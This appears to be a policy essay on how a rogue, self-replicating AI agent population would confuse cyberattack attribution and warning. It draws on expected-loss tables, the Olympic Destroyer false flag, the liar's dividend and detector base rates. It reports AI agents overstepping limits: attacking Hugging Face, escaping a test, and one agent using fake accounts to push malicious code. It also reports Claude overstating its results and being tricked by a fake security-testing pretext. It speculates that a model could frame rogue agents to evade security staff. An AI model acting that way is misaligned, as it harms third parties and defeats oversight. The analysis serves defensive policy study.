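The attack has already done damage, so the loss is 20 even when the response is right for the actual culprit. The loss is 100 in the worst case, in which the United States confronts China while rogue agents keep spreading.

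| Response | China did it (60%) | Terrorists did it (20%) | Rogue agents did it (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 20 | 80 | 100 | 48 |
| Cooperate with China | 70 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Strengthen defences and wait | 45 | 30 | 50 | 43 |

To get the expected loss, multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. For confronting China, this is

0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 100 = 48.

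Waiting has the lowest expected loss, 43, even though it is not the best response to any of the three culprits. If the advisers knew who the culprit was before choosing, the loss would be 20 in every case. Perfectly reliable attribution would therefore reduce the expected loss by 23, which is more than half.

Less reliable attribution would still help. Suppose investigators name the right culprit 80% of the time and are otherwise equally likely to name either of the other two. If the advisers then choose the best response given that finding, their expected loss falls by about 14, to about 29. Delaying a decision to wait for the finding is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than that reduction to the expected loss.

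Waiting is best when the advisers put the chance that China did it between about 44% and 67%, assuming they split the remaining probability equally between terrorists and rogue agents. Above that range they should confront China, and below it they should cooperate. Honest advisers who disagree modestly about the evidence could therefore recommend opposite policies.

### What a rogue population changes

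Now suppose that no rogue population exists, and the advisers still think China is three times as likely as terrorists to be responsible. They would then put the chance that China did it at 75%, and confronting China would become the best choice, with an expected loss of 35. The presence of a rogue population therefore raises the expected loss of an attack from 35 to 43, even if the population had nothing to do with the attack. It also raises the value of reliable attribution from 15 to 23.

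The rogue population also protects a guilty government. Suppose China did carry out the attack. In a world with no rogue agents, the United States would have confronted China and lost 20. With a rogue population as a plausible suspect, the United States waits and loses 45. China benefits even if it does nothing to frame the agents, though a government could also frame them.

A rogue population would also remain a suspect in every later attack. Investigators can sometimes rule out a terrorist group because its members are in prison or lack the skills, but they could seldom rule out a population with copies in many countries, some on machines nobody has found.

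Whoever started the population, some of those machines would probably be in China, so part of the evidence would point there. In all four runs of the exercise, players wanted to attack the rogue agent once they knew about it. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. If the data centre were in China, the United States would need China's permission to act or would have to attack a Chinese facility. Chinese officials would then face the same attribution problem, because they would have to judge whether the Americans were really after the agents.

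American officials might also refuse to believe a true Chinese statement that China had lost control of some agents, because a government that had ordered the attack would have a strong motive to say the same thing. Suppose the officials think there is a 75% chance that China ordered the attack and a 25% chance that it lost control. If a guilty government would claim to have lost control 80% of the time, and an innocent one always would, the claim lowers the probability of guilt only to 71%.

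Records that the other side can check, like those that tied OpenAI to the July attack, would be much more persuasive. If an innocent government is ten times as likely as a guilty one to produce logs that match the victim's own, the probability of guilt falls from 75% to 23%. But providing this proof might require a government to show a rival the inside of its own networks, and even an innocent government could well refuse.

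Some of these responses would conflict even if the attack were correctly attributed. The players feared that China or another state would exploit the crisis, and wanted ways to deter this while they dealt with the cyberattack. If rogue agents were responsible, the United States would have to threaten China and ask for its help at the same time.

### Whether governments would hold back

A few days after OpenAI's admission, the journalist Robert Wright described a similar danger in NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. He imagines someone using an AI agent to take down part of the US power grid. Influential people blame China on thin evidence, the president retaliates against Chinese power grids, and the two countries escalate to war. Wright thinks this is unlikely within a year or two, but serious enough to justify a major effort to prevent it. The newsletter also quotes Stella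 Biderman, who runs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, as saying that people would have considered the Hugging Face attack cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese.

Shashank Joshi, *The Economist*'s Washington bureau chief and former defence editor, disagreed with Wright. He thought officials were unlikely to wrongly blame China for an attack like this. Even if they did, he argued, the evidence suggests that retaliation would be limited and would not escalate.

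Research on cyber conflict mostly supports Joshi. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations rarely cause escalation, partly because their effects are usually limited. Public opinion may also restrain leaders. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in 2019 that Americans in their survey experiments were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack than after other kinds of attack, even when they thought the damage was comparable.

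But states chose to carry out most of the operations this research covers, and they generally had reason to keep the damage below the level that would bring a military response. Rogue agents might not know or care where that level is. The attack in RAND's exercise kills 26 people, which is far worse than stolen files or a few days of disruption. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with very serious effects, possibly including cyberattacks. Past restraint is therefore weaker evidence about a deadly attack by a rogue population than about another attack by a state.

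Wright mainly objects that Joshi assumes competent intelligence staff and a president who listens to them. An episode from spring 2026 partly supports both sides. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report, found that it had no basis and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, a careful analyst prevented a confrontation, but only after the military had started to act on the error.

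A leader can also respond in public before anyone has checked the facts. In 2016, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli threat to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false. Israel could settle the matter with a denial, but China would find it much harder to show that agents attacking from Chinese computers were not its own.

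If governments hold back, they end up in the bottom row of the table. They avoid the loss of 100 from confronting China over something rogue agents did. But if rogue agents are responsible, waiting still means a loss of 50, because the agents keep spreading while the two governments watch each other. The research on restraint is a good reason to think a mistaken war is unlikely, but a much weaker reason to think two suspicious governments would cooperate in time.

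### The US-China incident channel

Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China for dealing with rogue agents to be in place before a crisis began. In September 2026, the US and China agreed to create something close to this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, and US officials had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. At a summit in Washington later that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents.

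*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither government explains in its announcement how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. In late September, Huxiu described the channel as still a concept and said a main point of disagreement was who has the right to decide what counts as a serious threat.

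Bessent had said that each government would be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, but the details were still missing in mid-November. Public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel, which incidents to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that the incident channel is running.

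In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to reduce misunderstandings. The channel has no means of enforcement or verification, so neither government could use it to check the other's claims. It could still make a true statement easier to believe. A warning sent before the damage is more convincing than a denial made after an accusation, because a government planning a surprise attack would rarely alert its victim first.

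A government can only give an early warning, though, if it knows something has gone wrong. OpenAI did not realise in July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the US government could not have learned it from the company in time to warn anyone. Al-Sayed makes a similar point about the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which people often suggest as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to create these centres, which work around the clock and send notices about arms control. Each government knows about its own nuclear weapons, but private companies control the most advanced AI models, and some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them.

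The plan is even less suited to a rogue population. Bessent described notices about each country's own models. If someone in a third country started a population with a Chinese open-weight model, and it spread through rented servers in the United States, it would be unclear from the public description of the channel whether Beijing or Washington should report it. Each might also hesitate, since reporting it could look like admitting responsibility.

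The two countries' older hotlines, a Washington–Beijing line dating from 1998 and a military one from 2008, have a mixed record. In 2020, US defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack and reportedly used the military line to reassure it, according to Lawfare. That is encouraging, because it required one side to believe a rival's statement about its own intentions. But the 2008 agreement allows 48 hours or more for a response, and current and former US officials told Fortune (2023) that Chinese officials sometimes did not pick up at all. A rogue AI population that can double within days could spread much further while one government waited for the other to respond.

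The channel would help most if the two governments also agreed in advance which records to exchange after an incident. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests they could begin by sharing limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, but warns that distrust could slow this down, EconoTimes reports. The channel would also need to run on a secure line. Players in one of RAND's runs pointed out that a rogue agent as powerful as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, including the lines governments ordinarily use to call each other.

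## Olympic Destroyer and the use of rogue AI as a false culprit

A government that benefits when investigators suspect someone else can also plant false clues itself. A false flag is an operation made to look like someone else's work. One of the best-documented examples in computer security is the attack on the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Around the time of the opening ceremony, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors, cut off the Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, according to ITWeb's *Cybersecurity firm analyses Olympic Games malware* (2018). Its other victims included two resort hotels, a company that supplies software to ski resorts, and the IT company Atos in France, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*.

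The clues pointed to several possible culprits. Part of the code resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. SecurityWeek reported that Intezer, a company that looks for reused code, had found links to China. The security company Kaspersky found signs of Sofacy, a group widely believed to work for the Russian government. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that such a mixture of overlaps might itself be a sign of a false flag.

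Some of the overlaps had an innocent explanation. Two components of Olympic Destroyer shared code with other malware only because the programmers had all used Mimikatz, an open-source tool for stealing passwords.

### How analysts exposed the forgery

Kaspersky's researchers had access to an infected server at one of the hotels. On Securelist, the company's research site, they describe examining the wiper, the part of Olympic Destroyer that deletes files. Microsoft's usual tools for building Windows programs add a block of data called a Rich header, which lists the tools and versions used and how many pieces of the program each one contributed. The wiper's header was identical to one in Bluenoroff, malware that researchers attribute to Lazarus. If both headers were genuine, someone had built the two programs in the same environment.

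But the header didn't fit the rest of the wiper. It listed Visual Studio 6, a version of Microsoft's programming tools from the 1990s. The wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and it started with code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. When the researchers reconstructed the wiper's code and built it with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header from Bluenoroff.

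The attackers also seem to have left the disguise off one copy of the wiper, which someone in France uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the afternoon of the attack. Its header matched its contents, and it no longer waited an hour before shutting down the computer. Its timestamp, which could also have been faked, was 10:42, less than two hours after the attack on the hotels. The researchers think the attackers built this copy in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

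Kaspersky's two accounts of this work differ slightly. *The Olympic False Flag* says the researchers preliminarily attributed the attack to Lazarus, then reconsidered because the motive and other details did not fit. On Securelist, the researchers write that they suspected a false flag from the start because the match seemed "too good to be true". They found the match on 13 February and published their evidence of forgery on 8 March, about four weeks after the attack.

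### From the forgery to criminal charges

Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus, but it did not identify the forgers. On 15 October 2020, 32 months after the attack, a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* gives as a motive that Russian athletes could not compete under their own flag at Pyeongchang because of a state-sponsored doping programme. The officers are presumed innocent unless a court convicts them.

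The date of an indictment overstates how long attribution takes, because prosecutors need evidence they can use in court, and intelligence agencies may be confident much sooner. But even the four weeks Kaspersky took would have been too long for the players in RAND's exercise, who had to advise the president immediately and again a week later.

The same indictment covers NotPetya, which spread around the world from 27 June 2017. It displayed a ransom demand, as criminal ransomware does, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Prosecutors accuse two of the six officers of working on both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. Three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion, and estimates of the worldwide cost reach $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*.

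The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer framed a particular group, so analysts could compare the malware with that group's earlier work. NotPetya only had to look like the work of criminals in general. Blaming a rogue AI population would be more like NotPetya's disguise, because the population would have no headquarters and perhaps no consistent methods.

### What a false culprit has to offer

A useful false culprit must exist, be capable of the attack, and be unable to deny it credibly. Lazarus met all three conditions. It had used wipers before, and few governments would have believed a denial from North Korea.

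A rogue AI population would also meet the conditions for a plausible false culprit, once someone had confirmed that it existed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that agents can break into a company and move through its servers. A rogue population could not credibly deny responsibility, because nobody speaks for it. If an agent sent a denial, investigators could not tell whether it belonged to the population or knew what the other copies had done.

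Rogue agents would also make a better false culprit than Lazarus because the lack of an obvious motive would do less to clear them. It was part of the reason Kaspersky's researchers looked again at whether Lazarus was responsible. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a check that did not exist, and after a few cases like that, investigators might see an attack that makes no sense as typical of rogue agents.

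Rogue agents would still be implausible culprits for some attacks. A rogue population that needs computers would probably hijack them or steal money to rent them. If an attack instead wiped one country's election servers just before a vote, investigators would have good reason to suspect a government. Blaming rogue AI would be most convincing for password theft and server hijacking, which spies and criminals also do, often as the first step in a more harmful attack.

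Open-weight models would make the disguise much easier. The Olympic Destroyer forgery failed because the attackers attached someone else's header to their own program, and the two did not match. A state that wanted to imitate a rogue population could download the same model and agent software, and perhaps reuse the instruction files from a captured agent. Because the state would be running the same software the population runs, an analyst examining the victim's servers would find genuine traces, without a mismatch like the one in the header.

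This makes the traces much less informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose investigators think a state and a rogue population are equally likely to be responsible. They find traces of a certain open-weight agent, which 90% of the population's attacks would leave. If only 5% of the state's operations leave the same traces, the probability that the population is responsible is

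0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) = 95%.

If the state has adopted the same agent and 60% of its operations leave those traces, the probability is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 60%.

The state might use the agent because it is free and works well, as hackers used Mimikatz, rather than to deceive anyone.

### Agents that already work for spies and criminals

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

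The human operators chose the targets and gave Claude its instructions through software that divided each attack into small tasks. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. A human had to approve the attack, the use of stolen passwords to go further into the network, and the choice of which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

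Those few minutes matter a great deal for deciding who is responsible, but the victim would see no trace of them because the approval passed between the operator and Claude. The victim might work out from the speed of the requests in its own logs that an AI was carrying out the attack, since Claude made several requests a second at its busiest, but the logs would not show whether a person had approved anything.

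Anthropic could see more because the group was using accounts on its service. It banned these accounts over ten days and warned affected organisations where appropriate. It did not publish the evidence for its conclusion that the Chinese state was behind the group. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its results in these 2025 attacks and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to attacks run without people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ten months later managed without human checks.

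Hackers who attacked Taiwan's government in early July 2026 built their system on two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, and ran up to eight agents at a time. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes 12 waves of attacks over about four days, in which the agents mapped 21 connected government systems and cracked 85 employees' accounts. They took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

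Dream, the Israeli security company that uncovered the operation, found an archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files online. The files showed that people had put a lot of work into the system. Dream pointed out that someone had to adapt the system to the task, tune how the agents coordinated and refine how they made decisions.

The archive did not settle who those people were. CyberScoop calls them suspected Chinese hackers. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* describes a Chinese-language operator but notes that Dream did not name a group, and SecureWorld reports that neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed where the attackers came from. The operator's language is weak evidence of origin, especially in an attack on Taiwan, where most people speak Chinese.

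Nobody has claimed that the agents in Taiwan acted alone. But OpenClaw is the kind of program that, according to the essay on personality self-replicators, will probably spread by itself. If a population of OpenClaw agents had been loose in July, and Dream had not found the archive, a government accused of the theft could have suggested that those agents were responsible.

One person can carry out an attack that looks like the work of a swarm, without the help of a state or a team. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. A financially motivated criminal used another group of agents to obtain thousands of login credentials in less than six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

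### Companies and criminals who blame their AI

As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented case of a state blaming rogue AI agents for its own operation. Most organisations that have said their AI acted without instructions are AI companies, and the evidence suggests they were telling the truth. OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". Meta said a misconfigured test had let a model reach the internet and hack another company.

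Blaming a rogue AI can protect a company from punishment even when the explanation is true. For *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) asked lawyers how US law applies to hacks by AI agents. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that ran it, since no company had told its agents to enter another network. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models in order to commit crimes.

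Other lawyers think carelessness could be enough. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, said the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, knowing the tiger could hurt someone even if the owner doesn't want it to.

Nelson's comparison becomes stronger with each incident. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, it could say that it had not expected its models to do this. A company that gives similar agents internet access with weak controls in 2027 will find it much harder to say the same.

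Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant, wants a stricter rule. In *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* (Lake, 2026), he says that the owners of an AI that hacks should be criminally responsible, since they also collect the profits, and that companies should run all such tests on computers with no internet connection. Under his rule, a company that investigators could identify would no longer be able to excuse itself by blaming a rogue AI. But the rule might discourage companies from identifying themselves. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI came forward, and OpenAI's lawyers might have advised silence if its staff had faced prison. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself.

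Defendants have already used a similar defence without AI. In 2003 a British jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack from his computer that had disrupted the Port of Houston. He said someone else had taken control of the machine with a Trojan, a program that gives an outsider secret access. The prosecution's expert found no trace of one, and the defence replied that it could have deleted itself. If a rogue AI population were at large, a suspect whose computer contained an attacking agent could say that the agent had broken in. This would sometimes be true, and prosecutors would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

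Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wants AI companies to propose a workable system of legal accountability for what agents do. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Martin (2026) also complains that the companies' breathless reports about their agents encourage people to see the model as the attacker. This worry is reasonable even when the reports are accurate, because the more often the public hears about agents that attack by themselves, the more believable it becomes to blame a rogue agent for an attack. Martin also relays his Oxford colleague Brianna Rosen's fear that Western governments may not be able to control the AI tools they use in their own cyber operations. A government that blamed its own runaway agents for an attack could therefore be telling the truth.

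A misaligned deployed system could also blame rogue AIs. If a model inside a company stole credentials and left traces like those of a rogue population, security staff would probably search for an intruder and leave the model running. There is no evidence that a model has tried this. But Lake reports that in July 2026, when a Claude Mythos 5 agent could not solve one of AISI's tests within the rules, it used fake accounts to press the maintainers of an unrelated software project to accept malicious code. They refused. The agent had worked out that a request may be more persuasive if it seems to come from several people, and blaming another agent would take similar skills.

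### Whether people would accept the excuse

The "liar's dividend" is the benefit someone gets by dismissing a true accusation as fake. As people learn that fakes are common, false claims of fakery become easier to believe. A rogue AI population might give governments a similar benefit by making "it was the rogue agents" a believable reply to a true accusation.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this benefit for politicians in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real political scandals or, in two experiments, saw video of them. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake news or a deepfake. Some of these statements stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others attacked political opponents. The experiments compared these statements with an apology, a simple denial and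 no response.

When participants had only read about the scandal, both kinds of false claim increased support for the politician, including among people from different parties. They worked better than silence or an apology and at least as well as a simple denial. They mostly failed when participants had seen the scandal on video. A newer experiment, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), suggests that calling genuine video fake can work too, so video may no longer offer much protection. Fact-checking can eliminate the gain in support.

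Support for the politician rose even though the false claims did not consistently make participants doubt that the scandal had happened. Some may have wanted a reason to stay loyal. Governments might do the same. An ally that does not want to impose sanctions could accept the story about rogue agents without believing it.

In other ways, these experiments are a poor guide to an accusation between states. The participants were ordinary Americans judging politicians, whereas an accused government mainly has to convince officials who have their own intelligence reports. Blaming rogue agents also differs from a politician's claim that a story is fake, because the government admits that the attack happened and names another culprit. Investigators can at least check whether that culprit was active at the time.

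Public evidence of a cyberattack usually consists of technical reports that most people cannot assess, so it resembles the text stories, where lying worked, more than the videos. The experiments give some reason to expect that the excuse would reduce public pressure to respond, but they provide little evidence about whether it would fool an intelligence agency.

### How investigators could still find the people responsible

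Malware is only part of the evidence in an investigation. The US charges named individual officers and said which malware each had worked on, which prosecutors could hardly have learned from the code alone. The Justice Department thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter, Britain's intelligence services and the authorities in several countries for their help. Intercepted messages, payments and informants can lead to a person even when AI agents carried out the attack.

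What happens after an attack can also help show who was behind it. If stolen money ends up in somebody's bank account, the agents probably had an owner. The theft of Taiwanese officials' personnel records would suggest a foreign intelligence service, because a rogue population would have little use for them, whereas an intelligence service could use them to find people to recruit or blackmail.

People who use agents have to communicate with them, which leaves evidence. In November 2026 the security company CloudSEK reported on an exposed server belonging to Silent Lynx, a hacking group that spies on Central Asian governments. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) says the operator ran the Hermes agent mainly with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent could carry out some destructive commands without asking for approval,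 and it helped erase traces from the systems it entered. But the operator sent it instructions in Russian from a phone, through Telegram, and the server held records of how the operator had used it.

| Targets | Agents | What exposed the operators | Suspected operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, 2025 | Claude | Their accounts with Anthropic | A group sponsored by the Chinese state |
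| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Hermes and OpenClaw | An archive of their files online | Chinese hackers, unconfirmed |
| Central Asian governments, reported November 2026 | Hermes with DeepSeek models | An exposed server | Silent Lynx, with suspected links to Kazakhstan |

In all three operations, investigators found evidence outside the victims' computers that humans were directing the work. This is encouraging, but the sample is biased, because operators who choose open-source agents and keep their servers private are less likely to appear in a table like this one. Known false flags are also a biased sample, since a perfect one would still be attributed to somebody else. Olympic Destroyer shows that a careful forgery can fail within weeks, but not how often forgeries fail.

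A state might also remain legally responsible even if everyone believed that rogue agents were to blame. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

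A victim could make the same argument against a government that knows rogue agents are running in its data centres and leaves them alone. Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace, and in 2015 a United Nations group of experts listed it among voluntary norms. The duty also depends on what the government knows, and it may not know about agents on thousands of hijacked TV boxes. Once the victim sends it a list of the infected machines, it can no longer plead ignorance. But the list has to go to the country where the machines are, and a state that wanted to use rogue agents as cover would probably run its own agents somewhere else.

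## The surprise attacks of 1941 and 1973, and the problem of noticing a coordinated AI threat

A rogue AI population could make attacks harder to notice even if no one used it as a disguise. People would have to distinguish a graver threat, such as a coordinated takeover attempt, from the background activity of everyday thefts and break-ins by rogue agents. To stop such an attempt, leaders would need strategic warning, which is notice that comes early enough, and that they believe enough, for them to act. The United States in 1941 and Israel in 1973 both had a great deal of information about a coming attack, but neither turned it into strategic warning.

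### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941 and killed about 2,400 Americans. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) set out to explain why the United States was so unprepared despite having so many warnings.

Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or conflicting information around it. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. In hindsight this looked like preparation for a bombing raid, but at the time American analysts were also reading Japanese messages about ships in ports from Manila to Panama. Other intelligence suggested that Japan might attack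 Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. The US army and navy each held some of the evidence and did not always share it.

Noise also delayed the response on the morning of the attack, because the warning signs had innocent explanations that would usually have been right. More than an hour before the first bombs fell, an American destroyer sank a small submarine just outside the harbour. The fleet's commander waited for confirmation because he had received many false reports of submarines. Army radar operators then saw a large group of aircraft approaching, but the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers that he knew were due.

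Earlier scares had made America less alert, as false alarms do. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. US security officials came to call the whole difficulty "the Roberta Wohlstetter problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

### Egypt's exercises and the Israeli alert of May 1973

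Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli soldiers had watched the Egyptian army gather along the Suez Canal, but their commanders thought it was an exercise. This was a reasonable guess, because Egypt had called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times that year.

Israel had taken one of these build-ups seriously in the spring, when Egyptian forces gathered near the canal and a well-placed Egyptian source warned that war was coming. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on alert and called up some reserves, at a cost of about $10 million. No attack came in May, so it looked as if Zeira had been right and Elazar had wasted the money.

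In October, Zeira again said war was unlikely. He believed Egypt would not attack until it had bombers and missiles that could match Israel's air force. Two days before the attack, Egypt announced it was sending some reservists home. That night the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. This was hard to explain if Egypt was only holding an exercise, but Zeira did not change his estimate. The Egyptian source sent a clear warning the night before the attack. Israel had only begun to mobilise when the attack started, and about 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

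The May alert may not have been a false alarm. Historians disagree about whether the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, was bluffing that spring or had planned a war and postponed it. If Israel's preparations helped persuade him to wait, the alert succeeded, but it looked like a mistake because no attack came. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings can go unnoticed even inside the government, whereas everyone remembers a disaster like Pearl Harbor.

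Even if every earlier build-up had been harmless, the next one was too risky to ignore. By a standard rule of thumb, after twenty harmless call-ups, the chance that the next one is real is 1 in 22, or about 5%. At those odds, a $10 million alert is worthwhile if it would save more than $220 million when war comes. A full mobilisation would have cost more than the May alert, but the war cost Israel billions.

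### Whether noise was really the problem

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, compared attacks that defenders failed to stop with attacks they stopped. He found that defenders succeeded when they had precise intelligence about a particular attack and leaders willing to act on it. He disagrees with the view that attacks succeed because warnings get lost in noise.

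Six months after Pearl Harbor, US navy codebreakers could read part of the Japanese naval code, and they knew that Japan planned to attack a place its messages called AF. They suspected that AF was Midway Island. To check, they had the base there broadcast a false report that it was short of fresh water, and a Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted the codebreakers, sent his carriers to wait near Midway and won the battle. In 1941, by contrast, the diplomatic messages that the Americans could read never named Pearl Harbor as a target.

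Dahl thinks missing intelligence was a bigger part of the problem in terrorist attacks. Before the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa and the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials had general warnings but few details they could act on. In 1993, the FBI stopped a plot to bomb several New York landmarks because it had an informant inside the group.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* points out that even precise intelligence reaches leaders as somebody's judgement about how likely an attack is. It adds that leaders who accept a warning can still respond wrongly or not at all.

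OpenAI's failure to stop its agents before July 2026 fits Dahl's account better than Wohlstetter's. Its staff knew about the agents' message board in June, which was specific evidence that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart were coordinating, but they did not stop the test.

If Wohlstetter is right, a rogue AI population is dangerous because it adds noise. That noise matters less if Dahl is right and defenders have a good source of information about the takeover attempt itself. But the population could still take up the time of the people who would look for such a source, and make leaders less willing to believe another report about dangerous AI agents.

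### Too many incidents to examine

Suppose a detector catches 95% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary incidents. If there is one real threat among 100 ordinary incidents, the detector will on average raise 0.95 correct alarms and 1 false one. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 1) = 49%.

Now suppose that a rogue population has raised the number of ordinary incidents to 10,000, and there is still one real threat. The detector is as accurate as before, but it now raises 100 false alarms:

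0.95 / (0.95 + 100) = 0.9%.

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. If the defenders have time to investigate only 20 alarms and cannot tell which look worse, their chance of finding the threat falls from 95% to 19%.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Another detector with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged incidents, would bring the share of real alarms back up to 47%, although the pair would miss about 10% of real threats instead of 5%. But two detectors often make the same mistakes. If the first flags an ordinary rogue agent because it is copying itself between servers, the second may well flag it for the same reason.

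### Raising the threshold after false alarms

Defenders who receive 100 false alarms for every real one will probably want a less sensitive detector. Most detectors score each incident and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed threats. The table shows this trade-off for the same detector, assuming that the scores of ordinary incidents and of real threats each follow a bell curve of the same width. The last column adds the burden of investigating every alarm to the expected harm from missing the threat, assuming a missed threat is as bad as 1,000 investigations.

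| Ordinary incidents wrongly flagged | Real threats caught | False alarms in 10,000 incidents | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost, in investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 100 | 0.9% | 151 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 10 | 7% | 200 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1 | 37% | 402 |

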